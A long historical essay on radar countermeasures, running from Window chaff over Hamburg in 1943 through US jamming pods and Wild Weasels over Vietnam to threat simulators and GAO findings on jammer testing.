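German night defence depended on controlling each fighter closely. The Germans divided the approaches to the country into boxes, and in each box a ground station directed one fighter towards one bomber. The station tracked the bomber with one large Würzburg radar and the fighter with another. For the last stage, the fighter used its own radar, the Lichtenstein, which operated on 490 MHz. This was close enough to the Würzburg's 560 MHz for strips of about the same length to disrupt both.

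On 24 July Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, and each dropped a bundle of foil strips every minute. TracesOfWar's article on the radio war, *Now It Can Be Told*, puts a bundle at 2,000 strips, and the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* gives a total of 92 million strips. These figures imply that each bomber dropped bundles for about 58 minutes, which roughly matches the flight time from the North Sea to the target and back.

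British listeners heard German controllers and pilots become confused and frustrated. Searchlights swept the sky aimlessly. Only 12 bombers failed to return, and about half of those probably fell to guns.

Bomber Command attacked Hamburg three more times in the next nine nights. The first raid killed about 1,500 people, and the four raids together killed tens of thousands, most of them in the firestorm of 27/28 July.

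| Operations in 1943 | Bombers sent | Missing | Missing rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March–July, before Window | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24/25 July | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27/28 July | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29/30 July | 777 | 27 | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2/3 August | 740 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Berlin, three raids, 23 August–3 September | about 1,700 | 123 | 7.2% |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July–18 November | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% |

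The figures come from Webster and Frankland, with the number of aircraft missing on 29/30 July corrected from 30 to 27 to match both their percentage for that raid and their total for the four raids.

### How quickly the Germans answered

The Germans realised what the strips were during a raid on Essen on 25 July. By the second Hamburg raid, two nights later, controllers had stopped directing each fighter towards a particular bomber. Instead, they broadcast a running commentary on the height and course of the whole bomber stream, and the pilots searched for targets by eye.

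This change needed no new equipment. It achieved little on its first night, but on 29 July the fighters probably made nearly a hundred interceptions. On 23 August the commentary suggested Berlin as the target 67 minutes before the attack was due to begin, and fighters probably shot down at least 33 of the 56 bombers lost that night. The commentary was badly wrong during the raid on the rocket station at Peenemünde on 17 August, when it named five other towns in turn, although the fighters still found the bombers in the later stages.

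Changes to the radars took longer. One approach used the difference in speed between an aircraft and a cloud of foil drifting on the wind. The frequency of an echo shifts by 2vf/c, as in the proximity fuze. At 560 MHz, an aircraft approaching at 100 metres per second shifts it by about 370 Hz, and foil drifting towards the radar at 10 metres per second shifts it by about 37 Hz. To measure such small shifts, the radar has to send every pulse in step with the last. According to *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, a German attachment called Würzlaus did this by locking the transmitter to a small oscillator. Another device, Nürnberg, let the operator listen for the flutter that a turning propeller adds to an echo.

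German engineers demonstrated Würzlaus on 10 August, 17 days after the first Hamburg raid, and showed an improved version together with Nürnberg on 11 September. Neither fully countered Window. An aircraft flying across the radar's line of sight produces almost no Doppler shift, and crews had to readjust Würzlaus after every frequency change.

Changing a radar's frequency made Window less effective, because strips cut for one wavelength reflect others less well. The Würzburgs originally all operated within a band only 10 MHz wide, so one size of strip worked against all of them, but later sets could move outside that band. From late 1943, night fighters began to receive a new radar, the Lichtenstein SN-2, which operated on about 90 MHz. Half a wavelength at that frequency is 1.67 m, so 27 cm strips had little effect on it.

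### What the loss figures can establish

On the six previous heavy raids on Hamburg, Bomber Command had lost 6.1 per cent of its aircraft. At that rate it would have lost 48 on 24 July, 36 more than the 12 it did lose. The Science Museum Group quotes a similar estimate of about 35 aircraft saved. The Air Ministry calculated that week that 78 had been saved, but its percentages do not support so large a number. The drop in losses is much too big to be chance, and the weather doesn't explain it, because clear skies also helped the defenders.

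The later figures are harder to interpret. If losses after 24 July had continued at the rate of the Ruhr campaign, Bomber Command would have lost about 802 aircraft by mid-November. It lost 695, which is 107 fewer, or 13 per cent, well short of the one-third reduction that the Air Staff had forecast. Window could have cut losses by a third only if the loss rate would otherwise have risen to 6.1 per cent.

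Webster and Frankland believe it would have risen. German defences were improving, and many later raids went deeper into Germany, which gave fighters more time to attack. But many later targets had fewer guns than the Ruhr, and Bomber Command spread its attacks more widely.

The fast Mosquito bombers are an approximate control group because they flew separately and got no protection from the clouds of foil. Their casualties rose compared with the Ruhr campaign, while those of the heavy bombers fell. This supports the historians, although only 13 Mosquitoes went missing. The raid on Remscheid on 30 July also supports them, since eight of the 15 bombers lost were slow Stirlings, which had tended to fall behind the main stream and its foil.

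Losses rose over the four Hamburg raids partly for reasons other than German adaptation. Repeated attacks on one city usually led to higher losses, because the enemy could concentrate defences there, and the last raid took place in violent thunderstorms. Churchill's claim that losses fell to nearly half for some months fits the Hamburg raids, which had an overall loss rate of 2.8 per cent, but not the whole period to November.

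### The case for waiting and the case against

Commanders who hold back a countermeasure for another month accept the losses it would have prevented. In return, they delay the harm they will suffer when the enemy copies it, and they gain a month to work on a defense against the copy. Any progress on that defense will reduce the harm. Waiting is worthwhile only if these benefits exceed the losses.

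Between 1 April and 14 July 1943, Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany lost 27. The Chiefs of Staff thought that Window might have saved 286 of the British aircraft. Portal, starting from a lower total of 682, suggested 230. Both estimates are about a third of the losses, so they apply the same assumption to different totals. With seven men in each heavy bomber, the estimates represent between 1,600 and 2,000 airmen.

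Portal thought that if Germany had copied Window, it would have saved 16 of its bombers over the same period. This figure understates the risk, because Morrison was worried about the damage those bombers could do to cities. But by June the Air Ministry expected Germany to manage only 75 to 100 long-range bombers in a single maximum effort, and 10 to 15 in a steady campaign.

The best argument for waiting is that Window worked best as a surprise, and its advantage shrank within weeks. Using it earlier would not necessarily have made that advantage last longer. In May 1942 Bomber Command had only about 420 aircraft available on an average day, so a similar fall in the loss rate would have saved about half as many bombers on a typical raid as in 1943. Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, also thought the British timing was exactly right. An unsigned article on the website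 Weapons and Warfare reports his post-war view that German industry could have built many resistant radars if Window had come earlier. By July 1943 other work, including the V-2 rocket, had taken up most of German industry's capacity.

Tizard's point that the Germans already knew about the strips is also weaker than it seems, because Göring was holding the strips back for much the same reason as the British. If Britain used them first, that reason would be gone, even if German engineers learned nothing from it.

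The case against delay grew stronger as the German bomber force declined. Webster and Frankland call the delay of some sixteen months a successful bluff and perhaps the last achievement of that force. Churchill claims that the timing was about right, but he was defending his own decision, which Cherwell, his friend and adviser, had helped to delay. When the Germans did use Düppel, in the winter and spring of 1943–44, they achieved little because they lacked the aircraft to exploit it. They understood the technique well enough. Ghost Bombers, a website on German air operations, cites later German guidelines that equate ten long strips or fifty medium ones with a Heinkel bomber.

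Withholding Window was reasonable in 1942, when Britain had less to gain from using it and could be less sure how far German bombing would decline. By April 1943 the delay was hard to justify, except during the few weeks when ships and troops off Sicily were especially exposed. Even a reasonable delay has value only if people use the time, and after a year the British still had strips of the wrong size.

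### Withholding an attack and forbidding work on the defence

A government can refuse to use a countermeasure while its engineers keep studying how to defend against it. AI developers can likewise withhold an attack method and still study defenses against it. In 1942 Britain, the United States and Germany all refrained from using Window, but they treated research on it differently. Britain continued its tests in secret. The United States stopped flight tests but continued theoretical work, which produced a more efficient strip. Göring's ban covered testing, so it restricted the people who had to protect German radar as well as those who might have jammed British radar.

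Some defensive work continued despite the ban. On 29 October 1942, five days after the British intelligence report, a section of the German air ministry called for immediate action on a remedy. An engineer named Stützer spoke on possible techniques in November, and in December Hans Plendl, a leading radio scientist, received orders to start work. On 6 January 1943 the test establishment at Werneuchen reported on jamming by strips and recommended investigating a Doppler method devised by a Professor Müller. Seven months later, engineers demonstrated Würzlaus, which used the same principle.

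The timeline in *Düppel considerations* has no entries between that report and the Hamburg raid. Secrecy probably slowed the work. Engineers can calculate a Doppler shift on paper, but they have to drop foil to find out whether an operator can pick out a bomber in a cloud of it. A ban on mentioning the subject also made it hard to warn radar crews, who were unprepared for the strips over Hamburg.

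But the gap in the timeline doesn't prove that Göring's ban caused the delay, because German radar research had other problems. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy wrote in 1945 that Germany had standardised on a few types of radar and almost stopped research for two years. According to Weapons and Warfare, Germany had only a tenth of Britain's radar research capacity in 1942, spread over more than a hundred small institutes, and later had to bring about 1,500 scientists back from the front. Even with full permission to test, engineers might have lacked the staff to finish a remedy by July.

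The British had more freedom to prepare but were slow to make full use of it. Fighter Command had wanted Window kept secret until there was an antidote. Yet according to Churchill, work on British counter-countermeasures received the highest priority only after the June 1943 conference, more than a year after Cherwell's warning.

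## What was lost after 1945 and rebuilt over Vietnam

According to Price, American factories built more countermeasures equipment during the Second World War than those of all the other warring countries combined. The Radio Research Laboratory closed about six months after Japan surrendered. Twenty years later, American fighter-bombers over North Vietnam carried no jammers of their own to counter the radars that guided missiles towards them.

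### Closing the laboratory

Division 15 began preparing for peace in late 1944 by turning down new projects unless they met a clear need and engineers could finish them quickly. After the surrender, the laboratory and the armed services decided what to do with the remaining projects. Engineers would finish those that were nearly done or would be useful in peacetime, if they could do so by 1 November 1945. They would continue others just far enough to preserve the value of the research, and drop the rest.

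By November only 50 researchers were left, and they spent most of their time writing reports. The Naval Research Laboratory took the furniture, machine tools and workshop equipment. Some projects moved there, or to the Army's Aircraft Radio Laboratory, with their hardware and papers. The services chose what they wanted from the remaining equipment, and the rest went to the surplus market. Division 15's committee met for the last time on 6 December.

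After the war, American work on countermeasures almost stopped, apart from a jammer for warships called Elephant and a few low-priority projects. In late 1944 divers had recovered parts of a Japanese microwave radar from a sunken ship, and the US Navy wanted a jammer for those frequencies. Joe Kearney, an engineer, took the prototype to sea after the war and found that it worked very well against American radars along the east coast. The Navy kept the prototype but did not order production, because no likely enemy had microwave radar at sea. Engineers turned Elephant's receiver into the APR-9, which American bombers carried in the early 1950s.

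Kuehl's evidence makes Price's view of the field as dormant rather than dead look optimistic. Price's reason is that the services still had wartime equipment in storage and could call on people who knew how to use it. But in May 1946 the government's disposal agency reported $557 million of surplus military electronics, with another $1.6 billion to come, and 34 Air Force depots and warehouses could not supply even a rough inventory. Some officers later wore civilian clothes to buy back surplus countermeasures equipment. The Air Force had perhaps a dozen officers left with experience of radar countermeasures.

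Division 15 and the laboratory left long technical and administrative histories, but Kuehl argues that these were little use to planners because nobody had analysed why particular operations succeeded or failed. This had hardly mattered during the war, when the engineers and the few officers involved all knew one another. Once they went home, the Air Force had no way of turning their experience into doctrine or orders for equipment.

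### Two commands in one air force

Strategic Air Command flew the long-range bombers that would carry atomic bombs to the Soviet Union in a war. Tactical Air Command flew fighters and light bombers, mainly to support armies. By 1955 Strategic Air Command was good at jamming, but Tactical Air Command could barely do it.

Strategic Air Command began to revive its countermeasures work in 1947, when its headquarters had one countermeasures officer. That autumn its staff told the head of the Air Force to stop treating countermeasures as a special service and treat them as a normal weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the command in 1948, had led the B-29 bombers that attacked Japan and knew how jamming had helped them.

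LeMay's most important decision on electronic warfare was to add a sixth crew member to the B-52 to operate its jammers. Boeing had designed the bomber for a crew of five, none of whom would do this job. Without an operator, a bomber could use only jammers that technicians had tuned before take-off. In September 1950 Major Robert Perry, who ran the command's electronic warfare branch, came back from a design conference and suggested the change. LeMay agreed, although Boeing had to redesign much of the electrical system. Kuehl puts the delay to production at nearly a year and a half.

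An exercise in October 1955 gave some idea of what the command had gained. On the first day, the bombers used jamming and chaff against American air-defence radars, and controllers could not tell how many aircraft were coming or on what course. The next day, bad weather prevented the crews from using either, and the defenders tracked the bombers well enough to defeat the attack. The difference was large, although two days are not a controlled experiment.

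Tactical Air Command had good ideas about electronic warfare but too few officers and aircraft to carry them out. In 1952 it set up a countermeasures board, published a doctrine and asked for aircraft that could find and destroy enemy radars. It had only 13 countermeasures officers for 28 posts, and expected to have only five left by the end of the year. In 1955 it could supply just five old bombers for jamming in a large exercise with the Army.

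### Why only one of them recovered

Demobilisation explains why the Air Force had so little in 1947, but it can't explain the difference between the two commands.

Technical difficulty explains more. A fighter has little spare room for equipment, and locating a radar precisely enough to bomb it is much harder than jamming it. During the Korean War the Air Force fitted a few B-26 light bombers with direction-finders for this purpose. The bombers flew about 100 missions but could locate a radar only to within about three miles.

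Strategic Air Command also had serious technical problems, but it kept working on them. In a July 1955 exercise, nearly half of the 80 jammers of one type on its B-47 bombers failed because of faults or human error. In the October exercise, the overall failure rate was 9 per cent.

The Air Force meant the F-105 fighter-bomber to carry nuclear weapons into heavily defended territory, but dropped its planned warning receiver, chaff dispenser and jammer to save weight and $105,000 per aircraft. Technical difficulty does not easily explain the omission. By 1957 Tactical Air Command had warning receivers and chaff dispensers for another fighter-bomber, the F-100D, according to Nalty's official history, *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*.

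Kuehl's main explanation is that LeMay and the senior staff had seen jamming work in combat. This probably explains the B-52 decision. But Strategic Air Command had asked for better countermeasures the year before LeMay arrived. LeMay was also chief of staff of the whole Air Force in the early 1960s, yet its fighter-bombers went to Vietnam without jammers.

Budgets probably mattered at least as much. Wolk (1969), another official historian, writes in *R&D for Southeast Asia, 1965-1967* that the Air Force of the mid-1950s put most of its resources into nuclear weapons and the aircraft to deliver them. In 1958 and 1959 its chief of staff, General Thomas White, argued that money for general nuclear war should not go to anything else. Jammers for nuclear bombers fitted this policy, but equipment for a long conventional war did not.

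The Kennedy administration wanted stronger conventional forces, and a panel under the physicist Luis Alvarez warned that the Air Force had neglected research on non-nuclear weapons, reconnaissance and detection. The budget was slow to change. In late 1961 the Air Force's development command proposed a $40 million programme for non-nuclear munitions but was allowed to plan for only $15 million.

Many tactical pilots also doubted that they needed jammers. An electronic warfare officer at the Pentagon remembered colleagues from Tactical Air Command saying that they would outfly radar-guided missiles. This was more reasonable than it sounds, given how the main Soviet missile worked.

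### What the Air Force knew about the SA-2

The SA-2 was a Soviet anti-aircraft missile that first appeared in 1957. In 1960 one brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, and in 1962 others destroyed U-2s over China and Cuba.

The missile was steered from the ground. A radar that the Americans called Fan Song tracked both the aircraft and the missile, a computer worked out where the two should meet, and a transmitter sent the missile steering commands. Operators needed about 75 seconds to find a target, lock on and launch. Some 30 to 40 seconds before launch, they doubled the radar's pulse rate to get a sharper picture, and the steering signal began no more than four seconds after launch. A suitable receiver in the aircraft could detect both changes. A pilot with that warning could escape with a diving or climbing turn that the missile could not follow.

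According to Nalty, the missile could hit an aircraft up to 17 nautical miles from the launcher. It needed the first five nautical miles to drop its booster, arm itself and come under control, and it could not hit anything below 3,000 feet. Flying low was therefore a reasonable defence against the missile, but the North Vietnamese surrounded their missile sites with guns, which made flying low dangerous.

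The Air Force was also working on a jammer. By the end of 1963 it was testing a family of pods called QRC-160, which hung under an aircraft's wing, including one for use against Fan Song. Reconnaissance aircraft tried an early version in Southeast Asia in the spring of 1965, but the Air Force withdrew it because its internal parts could not withstand high-speed flight and its shape made the aircraft's wing tips twist.

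### From the first loss to the first success

North Vietnam built its first SA-2 site in April 1965 and had five around Hanoi by 10 July. On 24 July, four F-4 fighters were flying at 23,000 feet west of the city when a reconnaissance aircraft picked up a Fan Song signal and radioed a warning. Shortly afterwards, a missile exploded beneath one of the fighters, destroying it and damaging the other three with fragments. One of the destroyed fighter's two crewmen apparently died in the crash, and the other spent almost eight years as a prisoner.

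Three days later, 48 F-105s attacked two suspected missile sites. One was empty and the other contained dummy missiles. Guns shot down five of the F-105s, and the Air Force lost a sixth to what Wolk calls operational causes. In August, after a missile destroyed a Navy aircraft, the Navy also sent pilots to search for launchers at low level. They found none, and the Navy lost five aircraft and two pilots to guns.

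On 13 August General John McConnell, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, ordered a study of the problem. A task force under Brigadier General Kenneth Dempster received its charter three days later. In its report, the task force called jamming equipment on Air Force fighters over the North "non-existent". It recommended warning receivers for strike aircraft, modified QRC-160 pods, and tests of a two-seat F-100F that could hunt for radars. Tactical Air Command already owned 100 QRC-160 pods.

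Other parts of the armed forces had equipment that the fighter squadrons lacked. The secretive U-2 programme had a deception jammer that worked against Fan Song. Some Navy attack aircraft also had deception jammers, and some of these could find a radar's direction. Four F-100Fs with warning and homing receivers began test flights on 11 October, eight weeks after the task force received its charter. Engineers could hardly have developed the receivers from scratch in that time, so suitable designs must already have existed.

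The Air Force called these aircraft Wild Weasels. Each carried a pilot and an electronic warfare officer. The receivers compared the strength of a radar signal at antennas on different parts of the aircraft, which gave the direction of the radar but only a very rough idea of its distance. The crew flew towards the signal, searched for the site by eye and marked it with rockets, and F-105s then bombed it.

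Wolk dates the first Wild Weasel missions to 3 December 1965. Nalty writes that bad weather led to seven cancellations before the aircraft first went into North Vietnam on 19 December. Guns shot one down the next day. On 22 December Captains Allen Lamb and John Donovan followed a signal through mountain valleys and found a radar van in the middle of what looked like a village, with missiles partly hidden under thatch. F-105s destroyed the site.

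| Date | Event | Days after the first loss |
|---|---|---:|
| 24 July 1965 | Missile destroys an F-4 | 0 |
| 27 July 1965 | Raid on two suspected sites, six aircraft lost | 3 |
| 16 August 1965 | Dempster's task force receives its charter | 23 |
| 11 October 1965 | Wild Weasel test flights begin | 79 |
| 22 December 1965 | Wild Weasel team destroys its first missile site | 151 |
| 26 September 1966 | Combat trial of improved jamming pods begins | 429 |
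| 1 January 1967 | All strike aircraft in areas with many radars carry pods | 526 |

The early results were modest. Up to mid-May 1966 the Air Force planned 394 Wild Weasel sorties and cancelled 247, mostly because of weather. On the other 147, crews began 29 runs at missile sites and completed 13 attacks, but they saw missile batteries in only five of those attacks. Losses were heavy. That summer the Air Force sent 11 of the faster F-105 Wild Weasels to Thailand, and by mid-August only four could still fly.

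From April 1966 the crews also used Shrike, a Navy missile that homed on a radar's transmissions. In three months they fired 107 and scored one confirmed hit and 38 probable ones. North Vietnamese operators learned to switch off their radars when they saw a Shrike coming. Switching off saved the radar, but it could leave a North Vietnamese missile already in flight without guidance. Of 35 Shrikes that Wild Weasels fired over the southern part of North Vietnam between April and June 1968, none did visible damage. Even so, the radars there transmitted only briefly and at irregular intervals. Counting destroyed radars therefore understates what the Wild Weasels achieved.

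### Jamming pods and the return to medium altitude

The Air Force began testing a stronger version of the QRC-160 pod in January 1966. It contained four noise transmitters and a small turbine that generated power from the airflow. Ground crews set the frequencies before take-off, and the pilot only had to switch it on.

F-105s carried the pods on 19 four-plane missions over North Vietnam between 26 September and 8 October 1966. The last day's raid, on an oil depot near Hanoi, provided an accidental comparison between aircraft with and without working pods. In one group of four, the leader's two pods failed and the second aircraft had none. Both came under intense fire, and the leader narrowly escaped anti-aircraft shells, a missile and an enemy fighter. The other two had their pods switched on and met only light to moderate fire.

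Like other jammers, the pods had a burn-through range. In level flight, two pods hid an aircraft until it was about eight to ten nautical miles from the radar. The missile could reach targets between five and 17 nautical miles away, so under jamming Fan Song could guide it normally only in the inner part of that ring. The whole ring covers π(17² − 5²), or 264π square nautical miles. The inner part covers 75π if burn-through is at ten miles and 39π if it is at eight. The pods therefore cut the area in which the missile was most dangerous by roughly 72 to 85 per cent.

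In practice, the protection depended on pilots flying in a wide formation so that their pods' noise merged and the radar could not judge range or direction. A steep turn opened gaps in the jamming. F-4s could carry only one pod each until mid-1967, and one pod gave little protection.

Before the pods, North Vietnam fired an average of 35 missiles for each aircraft it shot down. Afterwards it needed 60. These figures, which Nalty takes from an electronics expert at Stanford, leave out much of the pods' benefit. From March to December 1965, medium and light guns caused 90 per cent of American losses, partly because pilots were flying low to avoid the missiles. With pods they could approach at 12,000 to 15,000 feet, out of reach of the lighter guns, and the pods also jammed the radars that aimed the heavier ones.

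Robert Belli, an F-105 pilot, remembered that when he received his orders, a pilot could expect to last 66 missions before being shot down. At that rate, only about one in five would get through 100. During Belli's year there, perhaps seven or eight men went down. This is one man's recollection, and the choice of targets also affected losses, but his account agrees with the other evidence.

The North Vietnamese soon learned to work out the range from several radars some distance apart and fire at the centre of the jamming noise. In November 1967 their missiles shot down eight aircraft in four days. American investigators found that some Fan Song radars had moved to a slightly lower frequency that the pods did not jam, and that pilots had bunched together to bomb more accurately. The pilots spread out again and technicians retuned the pods.

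### Would a permanent organisation have closed the gap?

A permanent successor to the Radio Research Laboratory would not have needed to discover much. In September 1946, Air Force planners predicted that guided missiles would replace anti-aircraft guns and asked for equipment that would let tactical aircraft home on enemy radars. Kuehl found little evidence that their plan affected policy. Tactical Air Command's own board asked for similar equipment in 1952, but electronic warfare had no powerful supporter in the command's budget process. Another group that could only do research and give advice would probably have had as little effect.

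A permanent organisation with money for trials and production could have flown the pods on fast jets in realistic conditions in 1963 or 1964, found that they were too weak, and strengthened them. The improved pod was not a radically new design, and it reached combat about eighteen months after the failed trial of spring 1965. If the Air Force had found the fault in 1963, it could have had working pods before the first missile site appeared.

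The case for temporary groups is that Dempster's task force worked quickly. It had the chief of staff's attention, and its first aircraft reached Thailand little more than three months after it received its charter. The Air Force's other attempts to work quickly were less successful. Its quick-reaction procedure for urgent electronic equipment dated from about 1952 (QRC in the pods' name stands for "quick reaction capability"), but the fund for such equipment was only $6.2 million in fiscal year 1966. In August 1965 the Air Force asked for $212.9 million for research and development for Vietnam, and the Defense Department initially approved $22.9 million.

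In July 1965 the Air Force also created a fast track for requests from units in Southeast Asia and hoped to meet them within about a year. By March 1968 it had processed 306 requests. It had completed 39 and cancelled 64, and the other 203 were still open. Wolk blames a shortage of money and the number of requests, some of which were for long-term projects that did not belong on a fast track.

Dempster's group was fast partly because other organisations had spent years on the problem. The Navy and the U-2 programme already had equipment that worked against Fan Song, and Strategic Air Command had trained many of the electronic warfare officers who later flew in Wild Weasels. A temporary group can bring such people and equipment together in a few months, but training the officers and developing the receivers from scratch would have taken far longer.

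## Captured equipment, threat simulators and independent testing

Before the Vietnam War, the US Air Force had plenty of fast jets for testing its jamming pods, but the Fan Song radar that the pods were meant to jam belonged to an adversary. To test against such a radar in peacetime, engineers need a test surrogate, which is a captured, copied or simulated system that stands in for the real target.

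### Five kinds of test surrogate

The least realistic kind is a computer model, a set of equations for how an enemy's radar or missile behaves. Engineers can run it at many ranges and heights and simulate missile attacks that would be too dangerous to try on a crewed aircraft. But a model contains only what its builders knew. The Pentagon's independent test office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reported in *FY15 Test and Evaluation Resources* that different models of the same threat often produced different results.

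A signal generator copies the signals of a hostile radar and feeds them into a warning receiver or jammer in a laboratory. This shows whether the equipment recognises the signal and how it responds, but not whether the response would fool the radar, because the test doesn't include a real one. The US Air Force agreed to pay $18.5 million for two such systems with support, according to Military Embedded Systems' *EW threat simulator systems garner $18.5 million USAF contract* (2023).

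A hardware simulator has a receiver and signal processor as well as a transmitter, so jamming can make it lose its target. *Electronic Warfare* (1988), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, put the cost of four simulators of the Soviet SA-6 missile system at $31.9 million. The armed services already had two others, so they had paid to develop the same simulator six times.

An open-air emitter transmits on a test range while aircraft fly past, so the test includes terrain, manoeuvres and the crew's reactions. Realism also depends on where the signals come from. The Air Force spent $61.8 million on a simulator that sent bomber crews the signals of many radars from a single point. It then decided this was unrealistic and began buying another, for an estimated $196.6 million, that spread the signals across the range. A closed-loop emitter tracks the aircraft and reacts to jamming.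 An open-loop emitter transmits regardless of what the aircraft does, and in that respect it is less realistic than a good hardware simulator in a laboratory.

A captured system can reveal features that nobody thought to put in a model. But testers may have only one, possibly an old version, without its usual crew or the rest of the enemy's defences. The price also depends on who is willing to sell. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American testers could acquire foreign weapons for their trials, but DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2012 explains that equipment from newer potential adversaries was not available. Sellers are unreliable and negotiations are hard to fit into annual budgets, so the test office later asked for money that would not expire. When the office can't get the hardware, technical documents are the best substitute.

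### Soviet fighters in Nevada

In 1968 American pilots tested a Soviet MiG-21 fighter at Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51. The National Archives' *Throw a Nickel on the Grass and Have a Doughnut*, which describes a declassified film of the tests, says the aircraft was borrowed. *Documents Declassified for Public View in March 2000*, on the enthusiasts' website F-106 Delta Dart, links it to Israel, which had obtained a MiG-21 in 1966 through the Iraqi pilot Munir Redfa.

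The project, Have Doughnut, compared the MiG-21 with American aircraft and worked out how to fight it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* reports that the MiG's aiming mark slid off the bottom of the windscreen in turns above three times the force of gravity. The MiG also lost speed quickly in hard turns. According to The Aviationist's *Declassified documents of MiG fighter jets testing activity at Area 51* (2013), the F-4 accelerated better than the MiG but could not match its sharpest turns, and F-105 pilots were advised to avoid turning fights.

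American pilots were fighting MiG-21s over Vietnam at the time and could have used this advice at once. But the project was highly classified, and the Navy could not get the results to its combat pilots. This was one reason the Navy founded the school now known as Top Gun.

Later the Air Force let pilots fly against the real aircraft. From 1977 to 1988, in a programme called Constant Peg, a squadron at the Tonopah Test Range in Nevada flew MiG-17s, MiG-21s and MiG-23s against Air Force, Navy and Marine crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red Eagles Over Nevada* puts the total at more than 15,000 flights, which is only five or six per working day for the fighter crews of all three services.

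Secrecy made the flights harder to arrange and the lessons harder to pass on. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Constant Peg* describes how ground crews moved the MiGs indoors, and pilots timed their take-offs, around the passes of Soviet spy satellites. Visiting crews promised in writing not to talk about the MiGs, and breaking that promise would end their careers. They could use what they had learned, but presumably could not tell the rest of their squadron how they knew it. The Air Force acknowledged the programme only in November 2006, and even then, the magazine reported, it would not say how it had acquired the aircraft.

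The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG* credits the squadron with giving crews the skill and confidence to defeat MiGs. This is plausible, but the effect of a few flights against MiGs is hard to separate from that of the crews' other training.

Secrecy also kept captured equipment from the people who built simulators. GAO's *Better Planning And Management Of Threat Simulators And Aerial Targets Is Crucial* (1983) describes an Air Force test facility that asked for intelligence on an enemy system and passed what it received to a contractor. The facility's commander then learned through unofficial channels that the Army owned the actual system. The Army had also hired the same contractor to build a working copy from much fuller specifications. The commander changed the contract in time.

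### Checking a simulator against an estimate

Few ranges have a captured radar to compare with their simulators, so engineers usually validate a simulator against an intelligence estimate. They compare the simulator's power, beam width, pulse rate and ability to change frequency with what analysts believe about the real radar. GAO did this for 46 simulators in the 1980s and found that 35 differed substantially from the estimates.

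One Air Force simulator had only about a third of the real radar's power. Burn-through range, the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft despite its jamming, varies with the square root of radar power, so the simulator would make any jammer look more effective than it was. If the simulator detected a jamming aircraft at 5.8 miles, an otherwise identical radar at full power would detect it at 10. In most of GAO's examples the simulator was weaker than the real threat, so a jammer could pass its test and still fail in combat.

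Test reports often didn't tell readers that the simulators differed from the Soviet systems they represented. The Air Force tested the ALQ-131 jammer, which protected F-16 fighters, against several simulators with significant differences. In its report, it drew conclusions about the jammer's effectiveness without mentioning them. Pilots also trained against faulty simulators in Green Flag, the Air Force's main electronic warfare exercise.

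Some of the errors were known from the start. While an Army intelligence centre was developing a simulator of the Soviet SA-8 missile system, analysts substantially changed the estimate behind its design. The centre kept the old design to save time and money, and accepted two simulators at $5 million each. Units used them for four years before the centre decided to spend another $3.1 million correcting them.

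GAO put part of the blame on organisation, because the officials who developed simulators also decided whether they were good enough. In an earlier report, it had found a Navy manager responsible for both airborne jammers and the simulators that would test them. Britain's radar testers had a similar conflict of interest before the Second World War. In 1981 American simulators covered only 61 per cent of hostile surface-to-air missile radars, 14 per cent of ground-based jammers, and no airborne or shipborne jammers. The Pentagon nonetheless replied to the 1983 report that its testing was adequate even where it was incomplete.

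Even a simulator that matches the estimate may be wrong. Engineers build it from the estimate and validate it against the same estimate, so the comparison cannot reveal an error that both share. GAO's count of 35 has the same limitation, since it measures differences from what analysts believed. In 1983, Defense Intelligence Agency staff disagreed about why intelligence for simulators was poor. Some blamed rules against sharing sensitive data, and others said the hard data did not exist.

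New evidence from outside the estimate of an enemy system, such as captured equipment or combat losses, can reveal errors in it. Comparing models built by separate teams is easier but less conclusive. Disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but the models may agree only because they rely on the same intelligence report. Engineers can also test a jammer against the whole range of values that analysts think possible. This won't correct the estimate, but it shows how much the jammer's performance depends on it.

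Since 2000 a joint group of the test office (DOT&E) and the Defense Intelligence Agency has handled much of this work. DOT&E has it analyse threats, help obtain foreign equipment and lead the validation of surrogates. This makes validation more independent of the services that buy jammers, but not of the intelligence agencies whose estimates it uses.

### The jammer that failed its tests and went to Bosnia

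The Airborne Self-Protection Jammer, or ASPJ, shows that testers and users can disagree even when they accept the same results. The Navy and Air Force planned to spend about $4.8 billion on the jammer to protect their fighters from radar-guided weapons, and at one time expected to buy as many as 2,400.

GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1992) reports that the Pentagon authorised limited production of the jammer in August 1989 despite marginal results in its first operational tests. When failures appeared in later reliability tests, the Navy changed the scoring so that software failures no longer counted. In 1990 the Air Force decided to keep using its existing pods on the F-16. GAO also records that Congress eventually barred further production funding unless the jammer passed its operational tests.

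Those tests took place in 1992 on the F/A-18 fighter. The jammer had to improve an aircraft's survival by 30 per cent compared with having no jammer, against a required mix of threats. It also had to do at least as well as the ALQ-126B, the older jammer it was meant to replace. According to GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1993), the Navy's testers in August and DOT&E in December both concluded that the ASPJ failed the criteria for effectiveness and for suitability, which covers matters such as reliability and maintenance. The Navy's testers found that, with the tactics then in use, it was not significantly better than the ALQ-126B.

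The Navy ended production that December. It had ordered 136 jammers and spare parts for $547.9 million, and it put the 95 already delivered into storage.

In June 1995 a surface-to-air missile shot down Captain Scott O'Grady's F-16 over Bosnia. Marine F/A-18s in the area carried the ALQ-126B jammer, which gave them no active protection against that missile. GAO's *Airborne Self-Protection Jammer* (1997) explains why the Navy then asked for its stored ASPJs back. In a 1992 laboratory test that used actual threat hardware, the ASPJ had been three times more effective against this missile than the Navy required. Against two of the other three types of missile in the area, it was about as good as the ALQ-126B or slightly better, and neither jammer worked against the third.

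The Defense Secretary approved the deployment in June. In August DOT&E had the Navy fly the jammer against the missile in Florida, and both test organisations concluded that it would work.

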